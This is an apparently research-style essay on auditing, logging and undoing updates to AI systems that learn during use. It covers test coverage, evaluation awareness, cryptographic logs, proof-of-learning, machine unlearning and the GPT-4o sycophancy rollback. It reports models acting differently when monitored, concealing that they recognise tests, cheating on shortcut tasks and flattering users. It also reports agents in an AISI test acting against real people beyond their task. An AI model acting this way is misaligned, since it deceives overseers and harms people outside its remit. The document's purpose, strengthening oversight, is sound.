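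Suppose a company updates its system every night, 2% of the updates are harmful, and the tests miss a quarter of those, the same share as the robot detector missed. On average, about 7.3 updates a year would be harmful, and the tests would miss about 1.8 of them. The chance of missing at least one in a year is 1 − 0.995³⁶⁵, or about 84%. To reduce that to 5%, the tests would have to catch 99.3% of harmful updates. The 2% is an invented figure, and nobody seems to have published a real one for a language model that learns from its users.

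Updating once a week would reduce the chance to about 23%, but only if a weekly update is no more likely to be harmful than a nightly one. That is doubtful, since a weekly update includes seven times as much experience.

The independence assumption matters a great deal. Suppose the tests catch every harmful update at three companies out of four and none at the fourth, much as the robot detector did across its four seeds. The average is still 1.8 missed updates per company, but only about a quarter of companies would have any, and each of those would have about seven. A company with one system has no easy way to tell which group it belongs to, because it would see a clean record whether its tests caught every harmful update or none.

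Supporters can reply that a harmful update that testing misses need not stay in service for long. If monitoring finds each one within three days, 1.8 missed updates a year would mean up to five or six days a year with a harmful version in use. For many products, that may be no worse than the bugs in ordinary software. The argument is much weaker if a few hours are enough to do serious damage, or if restoring the old version doesn't undo all the harm.

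### Whether a system behaves the same when it suspects a test

If a system behaved well whenever it seemed to be under test, all the tests would miss the same fault. Sandbox results would be too favourable, and so would the forecasts of any monitor trained on them.

There is already evidence that models behave differently when they are tested. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that awareness of being evaluated has influenced the results of alignment tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models before release, also found that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether they are monitored, according to a Chinese news report on the study (凤凰网科技, *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？*, 2026). In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), AISI warns that several of the properties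 that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute anticipated.

Evaluators can't rely on models to disclose when they suspect they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy research group IAPS, cites AISI tests in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. Opus 4.6 disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%.

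Awareness of a test does not always make a model behave better. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use, where agents came across warnings, restrictions or obstacles. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the correct purpose of the test changed its success rate substantially, and a wrong purpose produced a substantial change in the opposite direction. Some models may therefore have done badly because they misjudged the test's purpose.

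Results in a forum post from the same month, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), seem to suggest the opposite. peralice gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task it could cheat on by taking a tempting shortcut. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line describing the task as part of a benchmark "that measures agent behaviour". For the earlier Fable 5.1, the same line reduced cheating only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers a single task.

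The two findings may be compatible. The added line revealed what the benchmark measured as well as that it was a benchmark, and Hsu and Arnesen found that information about a test's purpose has a large effect. If this explains the difference, evaluators should worry most about tests whose purpose is obvious. A trajectory sandbox that repeatedly interrupts the run with requests for malware would be such a test, and a system that learns during the run would have months of simulated time to work out the pattern.

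More realistic sandboxes would help, but realism can make them dangerous. AISI gave agents internet access during a cybersecurity test so they would have the tools a real attacker has, and in a few runs they took sustained action against real people, outside the scope of their task. AISI then paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests and introduced tighter internet controls and real-time monitoring (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). A sandbox for a learning system would have to contain it for much longer than an ordinary test lasts, while its abilities might be growing.

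Developers can check some of their forecasts against what happens after deployment, and OpenAI has started to track the gap between tests and real use directly. These checks work for behaviour common enough to measure, such as how an agent responds to a warning. But a company would have few real cases for checking its forecasts of rare and serious harms until some of those harms had occurred.

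## Whether a record can show what changed and what the change does

An auditor who cannot test a system after every update can still examine the record of its updates. At the payments company, the record included Monday's memory note and Tuesday night's training, but it could not show which of them produced Thursday's code.

An auditor might want to know whether the assistant on Thursday is in a state that somebody approved, what produced that state, who authorised the changes, and what the assistant will now do differently. Evidence that answers one of these questions often doesn't answer another. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, similarly distinguishes regenerating a recorded step from tracing a decision to the rule behind it, and warns against merging such proofs into one "audit score".

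| Question | Main tools | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Is this the approved state? | Digital fingerprints of files, reports signed by the chip | Whether the approved state is safe |
| What produced it? | Saved inputs and a repeat of the training, cryptographic proofs | Whether the inputs taught the right lesson |
| Who authorised it? | Digital signatures in a protected log | Whether the signer understood the change |
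| What will it do differently? | Behavioural tests, scores for edits, checks inside the network | Behaviour that none of these covers |

### Identifying a state

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string called a hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same hash. Suppose the company hashes Monday's adapter when approving it, and on Thursday an engineer hashes the adapter in use. If the hashes match, the engineer can treat the two files as identical, no matter who stored them in the meantime. The engineer still has to trust the copy of Monday's hash and the program that reads the file in use.

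A hash cannot measure drift, because changing one weight alters it as completely as retraining the whole adapter does. It also covers only the files used to compute it, so a hash of the weights alone would miss changes to the assistant's memory file and standing instructions.

OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source security, has a signing format that lists every file in a bundle with its hash and puts one digital signature over the whole list. The signer creates the signature with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that somebody with the private key signed exactly those files. According to the documentation for *model-signing 1.1.1*, the accompanying software, signing through the service Sigstore also leaves an entry in a public log, where the owner of a stolen key could notice signatures that nobody in the company made.

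If the nightly training job signs whatever it produces, the signature shows that the job ran, not that anyone approved the result. To show approval, the company needs a separate key that the job cannot use. Signing also suits releases better than changes made while the system is running, because every new line in the memory file invalidates the old signature.

A signed file also doesn't show which files produced a particular reply. In an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, Sharif notes that no production system signs each output in a way that ties it to a model version. The programmer who noticed Thursday's code would need that link to know which adapter produced it. The company could mostly establish this link by storing the hash of the current state beside each reply.

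An outside auditor also has to rely on what the company's computers report. Hardware attestation shifts part of that trust to the chip maker, which builds a private key into each chip. The chip hashes a program as it loads. When the auditor sends a fresh random number, the chip signs it together with the hash. The company can't reuse an old report because the number is new each time, and the signature shows that a genuine chip loaded that program. For a learning system, the program would also have to hash the adapter and memory every time they change.

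This guarantee fails if the key leaks or if someone with access to the machine can interfere with the protected program. *OVIG* (2026), a paper on verifying outsourced training, calls such hardware an "important but incomplete trust boundary" because AI workloads running in it can still be vulnerable. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that chips occasionally save a signed hash of the weights in their memory. It rates the feasibility as medium, on a horizon of one to five years.

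### Protecting the log

A hash chain makes it hard to rewrite history unnoticed. If rₙ is the nth record and ‖ means joining two pieces of data, the log stores

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ rₙ)

so each hash depends on every record before it. If someone edits Monday's record, Monday's hash changes and so does every later one. A signature on the latest hash then covers the whole history.

A company that holds the records, the signing key and the only copies of the hashes can change an earlier record and recompute all the later hashes in seconds. If it sends the latest hash to a customer every night, the customer can detect any rewriting of earlier entries.

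Large logs usually use a Merkle tree, which hashes records in pairs, then hashes pairs of those hashes, until a single root hash remains. To show that a record is in a log of a million entries, the operator supplies about 20 hashes, which the auditor uses to recompute the root. Certificate Transparency uses this design for public logs of website certificates. In a draft of that standard, Laurie explains that the operator can also prove that today's log contains all of yesterday's, and that people can compare roots to detect whether the operator has shown them different histories. If an operator signs a receipt for an entry but later cannot produce the entry, that failure is evidence of misconduct. The published version, IETF's *RFC 9162*, lets a client request both kinds of proof at once.

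A hash chain or Merkle tree preserves false entries as well as true ones, and it cannot reveal a change that was never logged. For example, an assistant that reports its own memory edits could leave one out. The log is more reliable if the program that loads the memory file writes it, because no edit can take effect without passing through that program.

### Proving how an update came about

For a memory file, the log can include the old text, the new text and the conversation that prompted the edit. Changes to weights are harder to verify because an auditor cannot tell by inspecting an adapter whether it came from the edits in the log or from something else.

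Jia and colleagues proposed an answer in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021). The trainer saves the weights every k steps and notes which data each step used. A verifier loads one saved set, W at step t, repeats the next k steps to get W′, and accepts the record if

d(W′ₜ₊ₖ, Wₜ₊ₖ) < δ

where d is a distance and δ a tolerance. The tolerance is necessary because GPUs, the chips that do most AI training, introduce small differences between runs. To save time, the verifier can repeat only the largest updates.

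Forgers could exploit these allowances. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) showed that someone with the finished model could construct a passing record with much less computation than training required. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), Fang, Jia and colleagues found that stricter settings defeated those forgeries, then devised others that required less computation and worked across settings. They concluded that a provably robust version of proof-of-learning would require a better theory of how neural networks learn. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed a robust version as a task for future research.

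Much of the recent work removes the tolerance by making training exactly repeatable. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trace the differences between runs to rounding. If a machine keeps three significant figures, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each 0.4 is rounded away, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. A GPU splits long sums among thousands of parallel units, and different chips combine the pieces in different orders, so their totals can differ.

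The researchers wrote software that fixes the order on every machine and used it to train a model with 1.6 billion parameters. They hashed the state at every step and published a checkpoint every hundred steps, so anyone can repeat a step on an ordinary computer and compare the result bit for bit. Nobody could repeat the whole run on an ordinary computer, so the researchers hope many volunteers will each check a few steps. Training was about five times slower than with optimised standard software, and hashing every step reduced the speed by another 22%.

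*ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) applies exact replay to adapters, which makes it the closest match to the payments company's nightly job. The provider hashes a record of each training step, saves a checkpoint every few steps and seals everything in a hash chain and a Merkle tree. Because the auditor chooses steps at random after the records are sealed, the provider cannot prepare only those steps. The auditor loads the nearest earlier checkpoint, repeats the training up to the chosen step and requires the result to match the record exactly. Each checkpoint must include the optimiser's running averages, the position in the data and the state of the random-number generator, because the adapter's weights alone do not determine the next step.

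Xia and colleagues repeated 2,100 training steps on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, using the same type of chip and the same software as the original runs, and the results matched bit for bit. For a 7-billion-parameter model, repeatable training and record-keeping added 13–50% to the running time. In a separate run of 100 steps, they planted two false reports and one skipped update. A random audit stopped after catching one of the false reports, and targeted checks caught the other false report and the skipped update.

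If k of N steps are false and the auditor picks s of them at random, the chance of picking at least one false step is

P = 1 − C(N − k, s) / C(N, s)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 200 steps and ten picks, P is 41% if ten steps are false but only 5% if one is. The auditor also repeats the steps leading up to each pick, which raises the chance of detection somewhat, but a single tampered step would still probably escape. A nightly adapter job may be short enough to repeat in full. That would catch every false step, at roughly the cost of training twice.

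In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) reduce the overhead by recording a compact sketch of the weights at every step and replaying only occasional steps. On a model with 2 billion parameters, their method took at most 19% more time and 11% more memory. However, their practical version relies on a disguised program running on the trainer's own machine. They assume that the trainer cannot forge the program's behaviour, which is a strong assumption if the trainer is the party under suspicion.

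A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic argument that lets an auditor check that a computation followed certain rules without seeing private inputs such as the training data. *VeriLoRA* (2025) describes such proofs for training adapters on models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. A proof for one training step on one example took 122–249 seconds, plus 156–554 seconds to commit cryptographically to the values involved. Checking the proof took less than four seconds.

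At those speeds, proving a single pass through Tuesday's 1,900 edits, one at a time on one GPU, would take about six days for the fastest model and nearly 18 for the slowest. A company could use more GPUs or prove only a random sample of steps, but nightly proofs for every user look impractical for now. Replay takes far less computation, but it requires showing an auditor the data.

None of these methods would have flagged what happened on Tuesday night. The 60 edits with certificate checks switched off were genuine, and the training job learned from them as its designers intended. An exact replay would have reproduced the faulty adapter and confirmed that the record was accurate.

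### Storing states or storing inputs

A company could save every state instead of recomputing it. If each user has a 50 MB adapter and the company saves it every night, the copies take up about 18 GB per user per year (50 MB × 365). For a million users, that is about 18 petabytes (18 million gigabytes), which a large company could afford to store but would not without good reason.

Storing the text that the adapters learn from takes much less space than storing the adapters. Suppose each user's adapter learns from 200 kilobytes of text a day, roughly 50,000 tokens. A year of that text is 73 megabytes per user, or 73 terabytes for a million users, which is 1/250 of the space the adapters take. With the text saved, the auditor can rebuild any night's adapter by starting from the last saved state before it and repeating all the updates since.

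A mixed scheme keeps every input, a hash of every night's adapter and one full checkpoint a month. Common optimisers store two extra numbers per weight, so a full checkpoint might take 150 MB. The scheme would then use about 1.9 GB per user per year, a tenth of the storage needed to save the adapter every night. If a nightly update takes two minutes, an auditor can rebuild the adapter from a randomly chosen night in about half an hour on average, and checking one night for each of 1,000 users would take about 500 GPU-hours.

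Saved inputs are useful only as long as the replay works. The method of Xia and colleagues requires matching hardware and software, so the company would have to keep old machines and old code for as long as auditors might ask questions. *OVIG* describes exact replay as difficult to deploy in optimised training environments. With the software from *OPEN-1B*, an auditor could use different hardware, but every nightly update would run several times slower. Saved adapters avoid these problems, and engineers can reload them directly to undo a change.

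### Judging what an edit will do

Leshin, Shah and Timmis (2026), in *Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents*, tried to get from a record of changed text to a judgement about behaviour. Their method gives each edit to a skill file a score for one trait, in this case how far the file encourages an agent to seek out sensitive data. A text-embedding model, E, turns the file into a list of 4,096 numbers that represents its meaning. The method embeds the file before and after the edit, scales both lists to length one and subtracts:

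d = E(after)/‖E(after)‖ − E(before)/‖E(before)‖

score = w · d/‖d‖ + b

The researchers fitted the trait direction w and the constant b to labelled examples. A positive score means the edit moved the file towards seeking data.

They took 63 public skill files and wrote altered versions that clearly strengthened or weakened the trait, which gave 68 pairs. They labelled some pairs themselves, had Claude Opus 4.6 label the rest and checked all its labels. When they scored each pair with a model fitted to the other 67, the method got the direction of change right for 62 of the 68 (91.2%). Its ranking of the edits by severity also agreed well with the labels (rank correlation 0.82). The six pairs it got wrong all had scores near zero.

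A simple rule that looked for suspicious words got 63.2% right, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 got all 68 right when the researchers asked it directly. The case for the scoring method is therefore that it is fast and always gives the same edit the same score. A company can run it on every change and send doubtful cases to a stronger model. In a trial on a working agent, the highest-scoring edit added functions for remote logins and for setting up virtual machines, which is at least the kind of change an engineer would want to review.

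The labels describe the text of each edit, and nobody ran an agent to see whether its behaviour changed. The study therefore shows that a program can reproduce a careful reader's judgement, but that judgement may be wrong about behaviour. For example, a harmless-looking sentence led many of Vaid's agents to cheat. Most real edits would leave the trait unchanged, but none of the edits in the 68 pairs did, so the study gives no estimate of false alarms. Monday's note about certificate checks is unrelated to seeking data and would need its own trait.

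Leshin and colleagues suggest adding up the scores of successive edits to track a skill over time. That would help with slow drift, but the formula divides each change by its own length, so a one-word edit can score as high as a complete rewrite. Saving the same work in ten small steps instead of one could also give a very different total. The method also fails if someone submits the wrong files. A hash chain over the file versions would make that harder to do.

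*Agent Behavior Maps* (2026) proposes comparing what whole agents would do, without running them, by measuring how natural recorded actions would be for each agent. The error bound for a sequence of T actions is about T times the bound for a single action, so the guarantee is about 50 times weaker on a 50-step task. The guarantee is therefore weakest on long tasks, where small changes in an agent have the most room to matter.

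Cryptography can also certify the result of a behavioural test. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the auditor first fixes how to score the model, the developer then commits to a set of weights, and the auditor reveals the test text last. The developer cannot tailor the weights to the test and can prove the score without disclosing them. The proof does not cover training, so it takes no longer to produce for a model with a longer training run. Liang and colleagues add up benchmarks of the main operations to estimate the proving time for a 512-token text, which comes to 41–59 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds at 13 billion. A test with 1,000 such texts would take about a day and a half on one GPU at the larger size. The auditor learns the true score on those texts, but as with any other test, the score can miss behaviour that the texts do not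 elicit.

### Checking whether safety features survive

People can at least read edits to text. For changes to weights, Fazl Barez's essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes looking inside the network. Interpretability researchers try to identify features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to something recognisable, such as a harmful request. If they knew which 50 features produce refusals, a program could check those after every batch of updates, instead of sampling from an enormous range of prompts. The check might detect that the refusal mechanism was weakening while the model still passed its refusal tests.

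Barez called this a research gap in January 2026, since existing methods map a network whose weights don't change. Even with better methods, finding the old features in the new weights would not be enough, because a feature could still respond to harmful requests after an update had stopped later layers from using it. The program would have to intervene, for instance by suppressing the feature and checking that refusals fall as much as they did before the update.

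Checking only the weights can also miss changes caused by memory. Shao and colleagues' coding agent refused harmful requests far less often once it could use its own saved strategies, although its weights had not changed. A check of the weights would have found every safety feature intact. The program would need to load the agent's memory, present harmful requests and test whether the features still activate. This would require some of the sampling that the proposal was meant to avoid, though fewer prompts might be enough.

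The method also protects only what researchers have already identified. It could confirm that the mechanism for refusing malware requests is still there but miss a new behavior elsewhere, as in emergent misalignment. A reliable check on refusals alone would still be valuable.

### What a learning log reveals about users

A complete record of what a personal assistant learned also contains details of its owner's life. In the audit that Xia and colleagues describe, the auditor sees the checkpoints and the training data for every interval under review. Storing adapters instead of inputs reduces this exposure but does not remove it, because trained models can memorise and leak training examples.

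Plain hashes do not reliably keep records private. Someone who suspects that a user told the assistant about a penicillin allergy can hash likely sentences and look for a match. Xia and colleagues prevent this by adding a long random string, called a salt, to each record before hashing, which works as long as the salt stays secret. The public record in *Training Witnesses* is designed to let others check whether a given sample was in the training data. This helps expose a developer who trained on test questions, but for a personal assistant it could let strangers test guesses about the owner.

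Deletion also conflicts with replay. A company can keep users' text outside the log and record only salted hashes of it. If a user asks to have a conversation deleted, the company deletes the text and the salt, and the log's hash chain can still be verified. But nobody can repeat the nightly update that used the conversation, or any later update until the next full checkpoint. With monthly checkpoints, one deletion early in January could make most of that month's updates impossible to replay.

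Companies can limit how many people see the data. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests repeating parts of a training run in a data centre that both sides trust, and the same arrangement could give the auditor only a pass or fail. Leshin and colleagues have the agent's owner run the embedding model locally and send only the resulting numbers, though these may still reveal something about the text. For most personal assistants, it is probably sensible by default to keep hashes and approvals for a long time and users' words for a short time, even though auditors could then no longer reconstruct old updates. The case for keeping inputs is stronger when many people share a system, like the payments company's assistant, because one bad update affects everyone. For some products, legal duties to keep logs may decide the question.

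### A test of whether audits can reach behaviour

Anyone with a system's full state can find out what the system does by running it. An audit therefore helps show how an update affects behaviour only if auditors can predict changes with less effort than testing takes, or find changes that ordinary tests miss. Researchers could measure this with several thousand real updates to memories and adapters. Auditors would see the records and the results of any internal checks, but would not run the updated systems. They would write down which behaviours they expected to change, and a separate team would then test each system at length, including on subjects unrelated to the update.

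The sample would need harmful updates that look innocent, like Vaid's sentence, and the auditors should not know what kinds to expect. It would also need plenty of harmless updates, to measure false alarms. In the earlier example of nightly updates, checks had to catch 99.3% of harmful ones. To show with 95% confidence that an audit meets that standard, the auditors would have to catch about 430 harmful updates in a row. Leshin and colleagues' 68 pairs are far too few for this, and their labels are based on text instead of behaviour. If auditors did no better than a short behavioural test costing the same, companies would still have good reason to keep logs for tracing faults, but a harmless-looking record would not be a good reason to skip testing an update.

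## Whether undoing a change undoes its effects

The payments company's engineers can restore an earlier state by reloading Monday's adapter and deleting the note about certificate checks. Restoring a whole saved state can be exact, but people who want to undo a change often want something else. Some want to remove only the bad lesson and keep everything the assistant has learned since, which can usually be done only approximately once the weights have been trained further. Others care mostly about the code that programmers merged on Wednesday. Reloading the adapter does not change that code, and effects in the world are often impossible to reverse.

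Suppose each experience eₙ moves the system to a new state zₙ = U(zₙ₋₁, eₙ), where U is the update rule, and experience eₖ was harmful. Engineers can return the system to its state before eₖ by loading a saved copy of zₖ₋₁. But to remove only the bad lesson and keep the later ones, they need the state the system would have reached without eₖ. No copy of that state exists because the system was never in it. Engineers can't fully reconstruct it from the log either, because eₖ may have influenced the later experiences recorded there. If the system is a programming assistant, for example, programmers were responding to an assistant that had already learned the bad lesson, and their responses would have been different if it hadn't.

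### Restoring all or part of a state

A restoration is exact when it covers every part of the state and the engineers can confirm, for example by comparing hashes, that the checkpoint is the one they approved. An easy mistake is to restore only the part that people can see best. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, divides a persistent agent into five layers: pretraining, later alignment training, a written self-description, memory, and changes to the weights during use. Tallam scores how hard each layer is to govern:

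g = μc(1 − r) / (o + ε)

Here μ is how often the layer changes, c how strongly it affects behaviour, r how easily people can reverse a change and o how easily they can observe one, all on a scale from 0 to 1. The constant ε, set at 0.05, keeps the score finite when observability is close to zero. For memory, Tallam's values give 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.65 / 0.60, or about 0.61. For weights and adapters, they give 0.20 × 1.00 × 0.90 / 0.20 = 0.90. The self-description changes most often but scores only 0.02, because people can read it and change it back.

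Tallam presents these values as illustrations, not measurements, and the ranking depends on them. A company that saves a checkpoint before every update can reverse a change to the weights quite easily. If r for weights rises from 0.10 to 0.90, the weights' score falls to 0.10, well below memory's.

Tallam also tested what effects remain after a partial restoration. The agent ran on OpenAI's small model GPT-4.1 mini and began with a self-description that included instructions to be careful and open about uncertainty. Tallam replaced this with one that called for decisive answers and few caveats, then sent the agent messages from a user whose team valued speed. The agent could save these messages in memory. Finally, Tallam restored the original description but left the memory unchanged.

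A larger model, GPT-4.1, graded the agent's answers to five workplace problems, such as whether to install an urgent security patch when information was incomplete. On a scale from 1 to 7 for how strongly the answers showed the decisive style, the agent scored 2.0 at baseline, 7.0 after the change and 5.4 after the reversion. Tallam calls the share of the shift that remained the hysteresis ratio:

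H = (5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

This is weak evidence for any general rate. It comes from one small model, five tasks and a model acting as judge, and Tallam calls it preliminary. The experiment also lacks an important control, an agent that kept the original self-description throughout while receiving the same messages about speed. Such an agent might also have become more decisive because its user asked it to. In that case the 0.68 would mostly reflect the user's stated preferences rather than anything left over from the edited description.

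The experiment shows the risk of a partial rollback, in which a company may restore the file it can read most easily while most of the change survives elsewhere. It does not show that full restoration fails. The baseline agent had the original description and no memory, so restoring the description and emptying the memory would have recreated it exactly.

Even a complete restoration may not last. If the test server still fails its certificate checks, the restored assistant may write Monday's note again. It may also copy the pattern from the code that programmers merged on Wednesday. The engineers therefore need to fix the server, or change what the assistant can learn from it, before they let it resume learning.

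### Removing one lesson from the weights

If the payments company had trained a separate adapter each night and stacked them, the engineers could remove Tuesday's and keep the rest. But Wednesday's adapter would still reflect Tuesday's, because it would have been trained with Tuesday's in place. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) lists this among the basic difficulties of removing data from a neural network, since every update depends on all the updates before it.

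Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the influence of chosen training data from a trained model. Bourtoule and colleagues set a strict standard, under which the procedure must produce the same distribution of models as training without that data. Retraining from scratch without the data meets this standard but takes a lot of computation.

SISA, a method that requires less computation than full retraining, limits in advance how far each training example's influence can spread. The developer divides the data into shards and trains a separate model on each, adding the data in slices and saving a checkpoint before each slice. The system combines the models' answers, for instance by majority vote. To remove an example, the developer returns to the checkpoint saved before its slice and retrains only that model from there, leaving the example out.

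With 20 shards of 50 slices each, this method was 4.63 times faster than full retraining on a set of shopping records and 2.45 times faster on images of house numbers, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder image-recognition task, it was only 1.36 times faster, and the share of images whose correct label was among the model's top five guesses fell by 19.45 percentage points. Starting from an already trained model reduced that loss substantially. The method also relies on a vote, which suits classifiers better than assistants that write long replies.

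SISA works best when only a few shards need retraining. If the payments company had spread Tuesday's edits at random over 20 shards, the 60 bad edits would have landed in about 20 × (1 − 0.95⁶⁰), or 19, of the shards. Bourtoule and colleagues found that sharding saves time only while the number of removals is less than three times the number of shards. With 20 shards that limit is 60, which is the number of bad edits here. Dividing the edits by project would help, because most edits involving the test server would then be in the same shard.

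A developer who has kept full training records can also replay the training without the unwanted examples. In *Unlearning at Scale*, Abdullah X (2025) restarted from a checkpoint saved before the first unwanted example and replaced each unwanted example with a zero-weight blank, keeping the data order, random seeds and learning rates the same. On a model with 2.8 billion parameters, the replay matched a separate run of the same procedure bit for bit, including the optimiser's state.

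The saving depends on how early the first unwanted example appears in training. If m unwanted examples are scattered at random through one pass over the data, the developer will repeat about m/(m + 1) of the training on average, even with a checkpoint just before the first one. That is half the training for one example and 95% for 20. When Abdullah X removed a random 5% of the data from the 2.8-billion-parameter run, the replay took 3,136 seconds, compared with 3,183 for the original.

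A replay takes little work for a nightly adapter, since the engineers would have to repeat only Tuesday's and Wednesday's training. But it would still use the edits programmers made on Wednesday, some of which may contain unsafe code that the assistant suggested because of Tuesday's training. The engineers would have to find and exclude those edits as well. An exact replay produces the weights the system would have had if it had skipped certain examples and everything else had stayed the same.

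### Approximate unlearning and why it often fails to last

Most developers have neither shards nor complete records, so they try to push the lesson out by training further. A simple method called gradient difference minimises

L = −L_forget + L_retain

where each term on the right measures the model's error on a set of examples. The minus sign makes the model worse on the material it should forget, while the last term keeps it accurate on the rest. Other methods replace one of the terms. None guarantees that the result is close to a model that never saw the material.

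*Can Agents Truly Forget?* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared three such methods on facts about invented authors, scoring answers by how many words they shared with the correct ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, the strongest method cut the score for the authors it was meant to forget from 49.8% to 27.0%, but it also cut the score for the other authors from 50.2% to 34.4%. Another method, gradient difference, kept the score for the other authors almost unchanged but reduced the score for the target authors only to 43.5%.

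A model may also score low because it no longer outputs knowledge it still contains. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) distinguishes suppression, where the model no longer gives the answer to ordinary prompts, from attenuation, where the knowledge itself has weakened. It classifies most gradient-based methods as suppression.

Researchers can detect suppressed knowledge by training the model a little more. In one test, they split the unwanted facts into two groups, make the model unlearn both, retrain it on one group and ask about the other. If the facts it wasn't retrained on also come back, the model must have kept them in some form. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Deeb and Roger that used this test and found recovery rates above 88%. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) reports that 200 steps of training restored nearly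 all of a model's performance on a test of hazardous biology knowledge, and that none of the methods tested could withstand this kind of retraining.

Deliberate attacks matter most for models that anyone can download. In a system that learns from its users, the system's own updates may also bring back what was unlearned, with no attacker involved. *Robust LLM Unlearning* notes that fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated tasks can undo unlearning. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) attributes part of this effect to sentence format. Training on sentences about the same people in a different format did not bring back the forgotten facts, but training on sentences about different people in the same format did. A filter that searches new training data for the forgotten subject would miss those sentences.

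Newer methods make unlearning last longer but don't solve the problem. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, argue that the distance unlearning moves the weights is a poor predictor of whether it will last, because a large random change may wreck the model. Robust methods mainly change the weights that matter for the unwanted material and spare those that matter for everything else. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) presents a method that resisted relearning better than several older ones but still fell short of retraining. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) examines the more drastic approach of suppressing the material in one model and then training a new model from random weights to imitate it. The new model had as many training steps as the original, so this approach takes a lot of compute.

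A company that hosts its own model has an easier option. In the Gauss-Newton experiments, adding the same unlearning update again after further training still reduced performance on the biology test. The payments company could reapply its update after every nightly job, but each time it would have to test whether the removal had worked and whether the assistant could still learn. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) makes the related point that a model can keep its existing skills but lose the ability to learn new tasks while the unwanted material stays forgotten.

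Much of this research concerns facts, which are easy to ask about. A tendency such as skipping certificate checks might be easier to remove than a fact, because ordinary training on secure code directly counters it, or harder, because it can appear in many forms. Companies also need less than privacy law may demand. Bourtoule and colleagues point out that repairing a model after someone has corrupted its data requires a far less strict standard than theirs, because the repair only has to undo the damage to the model's performance.

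### Lessons stored in more than one place

An agent may hold the same lesson in both its weights and its memory. If someone removes it from only one, the other can restore it, which *Agentic Unlearning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls "backflow". The agent retrieves a lesson left in its memory and may train on it again. If the lesson remains in its weights, the agent may repeat it in conversation and save it as a new memory.

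Wang and colleagues clean the memory before the weights, so that the model doesn't relearn the lesson from traces left in memory. Their software keeps a graph of which summaries and reflections came from which original entries, so deleting an entry also affects everything derived from it. A blocklist stops the retriever from returning the original.

Items derived from more than one source are difficult to roll back. Suppose the assistant summarised Monday's note together with nine sound ones. Deleting the summary would lose the nine sound lessons, and keeping it could preserve the bad one. Under the researchers' formal definition, rollback removes every descendant, but their software keeps shared items that still have other sources. A summary kept this way may need to be rewritten, as well as having its source count lowered.

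Lin and colleagues tested whether a memory store brings back what unlearning has removed from a model's weights. They applied each of their three unlearning methods to two models, then gave each of the six resulting models a memory store. Scores for the authors the models were meant to forget rose in five of the six. The largest rise was in a Qwen model that had seemed to forget the most before it had a memory. Its score rose from 16.8% to 30.1%, and to 36.9% when it could also search a set of local web pages.

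Why the scores rose is unclear. The paper describes memory as a way for target knowledge to return, but one of its captions says the store contained no record of the forgotten authors. If the caption is right, the models did not look the answers up. Average scores for the other authors also rose, from 34.9% to 56.8%, so the models may simply have made guesses worded more like the correct answers. The study does show that a bare model's forgetting score poorly predicts the score of an agent built on it. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, similarly warns against treating a result from one checkpoint as proof of removal throughout a deployed system.

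### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, because the updated model was sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. The update was an ordinary release, not a runtime change, but the case is relevant because training on users' reactions was part of the cause and few companies have described a rollback in as much detail.

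According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, it had concluded from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the worst effects. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable.

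OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

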